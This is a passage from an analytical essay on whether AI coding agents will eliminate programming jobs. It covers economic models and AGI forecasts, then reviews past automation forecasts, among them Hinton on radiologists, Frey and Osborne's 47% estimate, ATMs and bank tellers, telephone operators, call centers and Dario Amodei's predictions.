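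These models describe what would follow if AI could do all the work, but provide no evidence that it will be able to. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replace any human skill. Both models also predict pay rather than the number of jobs, since everyone in them keeps working at whatever wage the market offers. In practice, programmers might change occupations, and employers might stop hiring instead of cutting salaries.

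*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) disputes that workers' income must collapse as automation nears 100%. In its model, more investment or tools that make people more productive can offset the shrinking share of tasks that people do. For example, if that share fell from 10% to 5% but each hour spent on the remaining tasks became three times as valuable, workers' income could still rise. This is a reason to expect that the last few percent of tasks could support many jobs, but it no longer applies if the share reaches zero.

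### Forecasts of when AI could do everything

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To qualify, a system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

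The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the first two of these by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, not the disagreement among experts. Superforecasters also put the chance before 2100 at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

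Near-term forecasts from the same panel were probably too cautious. The median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects faster progress, tracks a milestone more directly related to programmers' jobs. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier. But a company could prefer AI to its engineers and still keep both, so reaching even this milestone wouldn't imply that anyone loses a job.

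The panel's definition doesn't settle the dispute either. An AI that does 90% of the tasks in every profession still leaves the last 10% that Amodei described, and few employers would replace people with something that costs five times as much. But agents could also learn all of programming decades before they master every other office job. The panel's dates are evidence about how soon AI might become broadly capable, but forecasters can't treat them as dates for the end of programming jobs.

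Even if forecasters agreed on when AI would become highly capable, their employment forecasts might not be much closer together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study (2026) describes a scenario in which, among other things, AI outperforms all software engineers by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it came true, the median economist expected the share of US adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with about half of the drop due to AI. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, so economists could not rule out a very small effect even with AI this capable.

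### An observation that would separate the two views

Total employment can't yet show whether the bottleneck will last or agents will take over review next, because it could grow in either case while people still control some of the stages. The shift of labor from coding to review that Chen and Stratton estimated doesn't settle the question either, because people on both sides would predict it.

A better test would look at what firms do after agents become as good as people at one of the protected stages. Researchers could give human reviewers and agents the same code changes, some with known bugs, and find firms where the agents catch at least as many bugs as the people do. They could then count the hours people at those firms spend on review per finished feature. If those hours level off above zero even as models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that something other than agents'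 limited ability keeps people reviewing code. If firms begin to release software to paying customers without human review, and serious failures become no more common, the threshold view gains support. Researchers could also test whether agents can decide what to build by comparing how much customers use features chosen by agents and features chosen by people.

Researchers would have to follow firms for several years, since contracts and habits could keep reviewers employed after they are no longer needed. They may learn sooner from new companies, which have no existing staff to protect. If a start-up sold reliable software to banks without anyone specifying or checking the code, that would be strong evidence that these stages can be automated. The number of people it employed to deal with the banks would show how much work was left.

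## Earlier automation forecasts and how they turned out

Long before coding agents existed, people were forecasting job losses based on what machines could do. Most of these forecasts combine a prediction about what a machine will be able to do with one about how many people will still have jobs afterward, and the first can come true even if the second doesn't.

### Radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though a longer quotation in Inside Story includes "It might be ten years". The evidence was that software had recently become good at recognizing what was in a picture. Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected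 and that the argument seemed compelling.

The ten years have now passed, and radiology has grown. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that radiologists earned $571,000 on average that year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that radiology jobs will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

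Gans separates Hinton's prediction about software from his advice about training. The advice would follow from the prediction only if radiologists did nothing but read scans and hospitals wanted no more scans than before. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Demand for scans also grew, which experts who spoke to CNN attributed to an aging population and heavier use of imaging in diagnosis. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

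A famous forecast can affect the figures that people later use to judge it. A medical resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions. If enough students did the same, hospitals would run short of radiologists and pay would rise even while AI took over part of the work. High pay is therefore weaker evidence against Hinton's forecast than the growth in staff.

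### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization. They asked machine-learning experts whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then used those answers to train an algorithm that estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations from features such as originality and manual dexterity. They counted any occupation above 70% as high risk.

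"The Future of Employment" tested its algorithm by hiding half of the experts' answers and having the algorithm predict them. Given one occupation the experts considered automatable and one they didn't, the algorithm ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the algorithm had learned the experts' opinions, but not whether those opinions were right.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) said that the jobs it classed as high-risk were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". It did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and it listed factors it had left out, including wages, regulation and public resistance. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and said nothing about the pace of automation. They are right that it didn't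 forecast job losses, but it did address pace, because it also described its probabilities as a rough timeline. The first decade ended in 2023 and the second ends in 2033.

Other researchers used the same experts' answers and got much lower figures. A group at the University of Mannheim estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, and the OECD estimated 14%. Both used data on individual workers, because two people with the same job title may do different things. Osborne and Frey doubt that truck drivers' work varies enough to explain such a gap. Some of the gap comes from the choice of cutoff. The OECD gave another 32% of jobs a 50% to 70% chance of being automated, so a cutoff of 50% instead of 70% would have raised its estimate from 14% to 46%.

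Osborne and Frey also defended their algorithm's result that computers could replace waiters, which contradicted the experts. They wrote that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the algorithm right. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019, and the United States still has more than two million waiters. Like a showcase demonstration, the chain showed that restaurants could operate without waiters, but not that other businesses would want to do the same.

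The scores could also be too low. The 2013 paper gave developers of software applications about a 4% chance of automation, on the assumption that creative work would resist automation for decades. A forecaster who relied on its scores would have considered waiters at much greater risk than programmers.

### Tests of exposure scores

*Oops* (2022), a post from the US technology think tank ITIF, compared the 2013 risk scores with what happened to each occupation from 2013 to 2021. Occupations with higher scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation between occupations (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Employment grew 16.4% for insurance underwriters, who were at the top of the risk ranking, and fell 8.9% for recreational therapists, who were at the bottom.

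ITIF presents this as a failed forecast of 47% job losses, but Frey and Osborne's paper never made that forecast. The correlation is at least in the direction they would have expected, and the period covers less than half of their two decades. But someone choosing a career would have learned almost nothing from the scores.

A weak correlation could also reflect a trend people already knew about, such as the long decline of routine office work. Two Australian economists tested for this using US employment data from 2013 to 2018 and found that the scores predicted employment no better than older measures of how routine an occupation's tasks are. In their summary for The Conversation, *Should we believe headlines*, they call the predictions "not well-founded".

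Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) tested several newer scores in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, using unemployment insurance records from US states for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted which occupations would have more unemployment or more people leaving their jobs. A combination of the scores did much better, but a combination fitted to past outcomes may not work for a new kind of AI, and the records end two years before ChatGPT's release.

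Anthropic's records of how people use Claude should be a better guide than experts' guesses about what AI could do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to other workers. McCrory did find weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, as the ADP payroll data also show. Exposure scores may therefore help predict who gets hired but be of little use in predicting who becomes unemployed.

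### Jobs that could move abroad

Computers and cheap communications also let employers send work to people in other countries. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were or would become "offshorable" within a decade or two. He read descriptions of more than 800 occupations and judged whether the work had to happen in a particular place or face to face. He gave computer programmers the highest possible score for offshorability.

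Blinder estimated how many jobs could move abroad, and said that many of them would stay. Journalists often reported this as a forecast that tens of millions of Americans would lose their jobs. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) found that most of the work had stayed in the country, and that people in the offshorable occupations had become more likely to work from home. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which makes its money from remote work, but the general result isn't in doubt. Employers mostly chose not to send the work abroad, perhaps because distance and time zones made it harder to coordinate.

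The number of Americans with the job title "computer programmer", Blinder's top-ranked occupation, fell from about 389,000 in 2005 to under 150,000 in 2023. That fall doesn't by itself show that the work moved abroad, because the number of software developers, who do much of the same work, rose to the record that Bessen reported. Blinder's range extends to 2027, and the spread of remote work since the pandemic may have made some of these jobs easier to move.

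### Self-driving trucks

In October 2016 Otto, a start-up owned by Uber, sent a truck carrying about 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles down a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back of the cab. The following year the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, published *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*. The report warned that driverless trucks could reduce the need for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030.

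Uber closed its self-driving truck program in 2018. US employment of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to just over 2 million in 2024. Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

The forecast ran into trouble over reliability, the second link in the chain from demonstration to jobs. A truck that can drive down one highway on a clear day still has to cope with storms, roadworks and breakdowns. Because the trucks arrived late, the case offers little evidence about what will happen to drivers once companies can buy a truck that works. The 2030 deadline has not passed, but a 50% reduction by then now looks very unlikely.

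Some experts instead underestimated progress in automated driving. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that it had self-driving cars on public roads.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are probably the best-known example of workers whose jobs survived automation. The American name for cash machines, automated teller machines, shows that people expected them to replace tellers, though no single dated forecast became famous. US banks installed about 400,000 machines, but the number of tellers rose slightly, from around 500,000 in 1980 to around 550,000 in 2010.

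According to research Bessen published in 2015, ATMs reduced the number of tellers the average city branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of city branches by 43%. On those figures, city branches together still needed about 93% as many tellers as before (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other products. ATMs were only part of the reason for the new branches, because the government had also relaxed its limits on where banks could open them.

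In June 2011, President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with fewer workers. Critics pointed out that there were more tellers than before the machines spread. But the number of tellers then fell by more than a third, to about 350,000 in the early 2020s. Customers had started using their phones for banking, so banks needed fewer branches.

The rise in branches had depended on customers having a reason to visit. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks, while phones removed the need for most visits. Whether the history of tellers suggests that programmers are safe depends on whether coding agents are more like the cash machine or the phone. If customers eventually ask an agent for what they want instead of buying a program, a study of how agents affect software teams could miss the larger change.

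### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened when AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches, which let customers dial numbers themselves. In records from the 1910s, AT&T projected that the switches would reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%.

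The projection was roughly right. Cities switched over at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. When they did, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

More demand couldn't save these jobs, because an exchange with mechanical switches could handle extra local calls without extra operators. The work resembled the last row of the demand calculation, where machines do 100% of it. Operators still handled long-distance calls and emergencies, but that took far fewer people, and AT&T preferred experienced ones. AT&T also had better information than most forecasters, because it was predicting the effect of its own equipment on its own staff and controlled when the change happened.

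Young women who entered the job market later were as likely to have a job as earlier entrants had been. They found work as secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not previously employed any, or in lower-paid jobs such as food service. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that their wages fell significantly, though wage data for the period are limited.

Women who were already operators did worse. The researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, including those who had married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Total employment held up even as individual workers lost careers, so the total alone did not show these losses.

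Replacing telephone operators with automatic switching took decades across the country, even though each exchange changed over in minutes. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T didn't recommend it until 1917, when the equipment had improved and operators had become expensive. About 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last ones changed in 1978. Someone who saw the first automatic exchange and predicted the end of the operator's occupation would have been right, but would have waited decades to see it. Coding agents need no new wiring, so they can spread much faster.

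### Call centers

Call centers are a more recent case, and one closer to office work. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, the chief executive of the Indian technology company TCS, told the *Financial Times* that AI could leave minimal need for call centers in as little as a year. Companies were already using chatbots that could answer routine questions.

The year passed and the industry was still hiring in some countries. Call center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. One explanation is that AI makes it easier to buy labor from abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade work more easily when language is less of a barrier. The magazine compares this to an early eBay translation feature, which raised exports by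 17.5%. Others think the industry survives because AI is still not good enough.

In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

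The Philippine figure is consistent with this. Most of the growth there came before the worldwide peak, and an industry can expand in one country while shrinking overall. When a US company moves its support jobs to Manila, the Philippine total rises, but the company's American employees lose their jobs.

A fall of 5.3% in less than three years is about 2% a year, much slower than Krithivasan suggested, but it ended more than a decade of growth. A forecaster who cited the Philippine numbers in May 2026 as evidence that AI creates call center jobs would have had to reconsider by October. The timing alone can't show how much of the fall chatbots caused.

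### Dario Amodei's forecasts

People often quote two of Amodei's forecasts together, though one was about code and the other about employment. At the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure. He said programmers would become more productive as long as those tasks remained, but that AI would eventually take over those tasks too, though he didn't say when.

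The six months in Dario Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that it was nowhere near true of the industry. In October Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company's average was closer to 50% of merged code. The share might have approached 90% if it included all throwaway scripts.

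Individual engineers reached the forecast level before Anthropic as a whole did. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had written no code by hand for more than two months. Across the company, the share of code written by AI rose from over 80% in May to over 90% by September, so even at Anthropic the forecast came true about a year late.

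For the industry as a whole, the answer depends on whether the percentage is a share of all new lines or an average across developers. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI probably was generating 90% of new lines of code, although the blog had saved the forecast expecting to ridicule it. Developers surveyed by JetBrains a few months later said agents had fully written about 47% of their code. Both figures could be right. Suppose nine developers each produce 500 lines a week, half of them with agents, and a tenth developer produces 50,000, all with agents. AI then writes 96% of the lines, while the average developer's share is 55%.

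Amodei said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company still needs "just as many software engineers" and might need more, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company*. The record number of US software developers is consistent with that so far. By contrast, a popular post described in State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* turned the company's 80% share of AI-written code into a claim about 80% of its engineers.

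The other forecast was directly about employment. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, as Lichtenberg notes, so the forecast didn't come true within one year, but it still could by 2030. US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007, though a financial crisis caused that increase.

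Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level jobs could go will be hard to check, because no official statistic counts entry-level jobs. The nearest measure is young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, which has fallen by far less than half. The word "could" also makes the forecast difficult to disprove. McCrory has made a more testable forecast, that AI won't have noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027.

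Anthropic has since described three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) led with a loss of that size in four years. That is a scenario, so it won't necessarily be a failed forecast if it doesn't happen.

| Forecast | Claim about capability | Claim about employment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers could do 47% of jobs | No estimate of losses | 2023 to 2033 |
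| Blinder, 2007 | 22–29% of jobs could move abroad | No estimate of losses | 2017 to 2027 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | No need to train more radiologists | Passed (2021, or 2026 at the latest) |
| International Transport Forum, 2017 | Driverless trucks in wide use | 50–70% fewer drivers needed | 2030 |
| Krithivasan, 2024 | AI handles most customer calls | Minimal need for call centers | Passed (2025 at the earliest) |
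| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Programmers still needed for now | Passed (September 2025) |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI can do entry-level office work | Half of those jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 |

### Why these cases are a selected sample

These cases are a poor guide to how often forecasts of job losses fail. People remember forecasts partly because they were extreme, and extreme forecasts are more likely to be wrong. A company's correct forecast that it would need 10% fewer clerks wouldn't become well known. People also choose examples to suit an argument. Optimists mention bank tellers and radiologists, while pessimists prefer telephone operators.

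Five cases are also too few to give a useful success rate. Of the five occupations covered here that machines threatened, two (operators and tellers) eventually lost a large share of their jobs. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of threatened occupations that suffer such losses could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The count also depends on the date, because by 2010 only the operators had lost a large share of their jobs.

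A better method is to start with a complete list of occupations. Bessen did this with the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the elevator operator. This suggests that automation rarely eliminates whole occupations, but the count leaves out those that have shrunk without disappearing. Telephone operators, for example, don't count as eliminated because a few thousand of them still have jobs.
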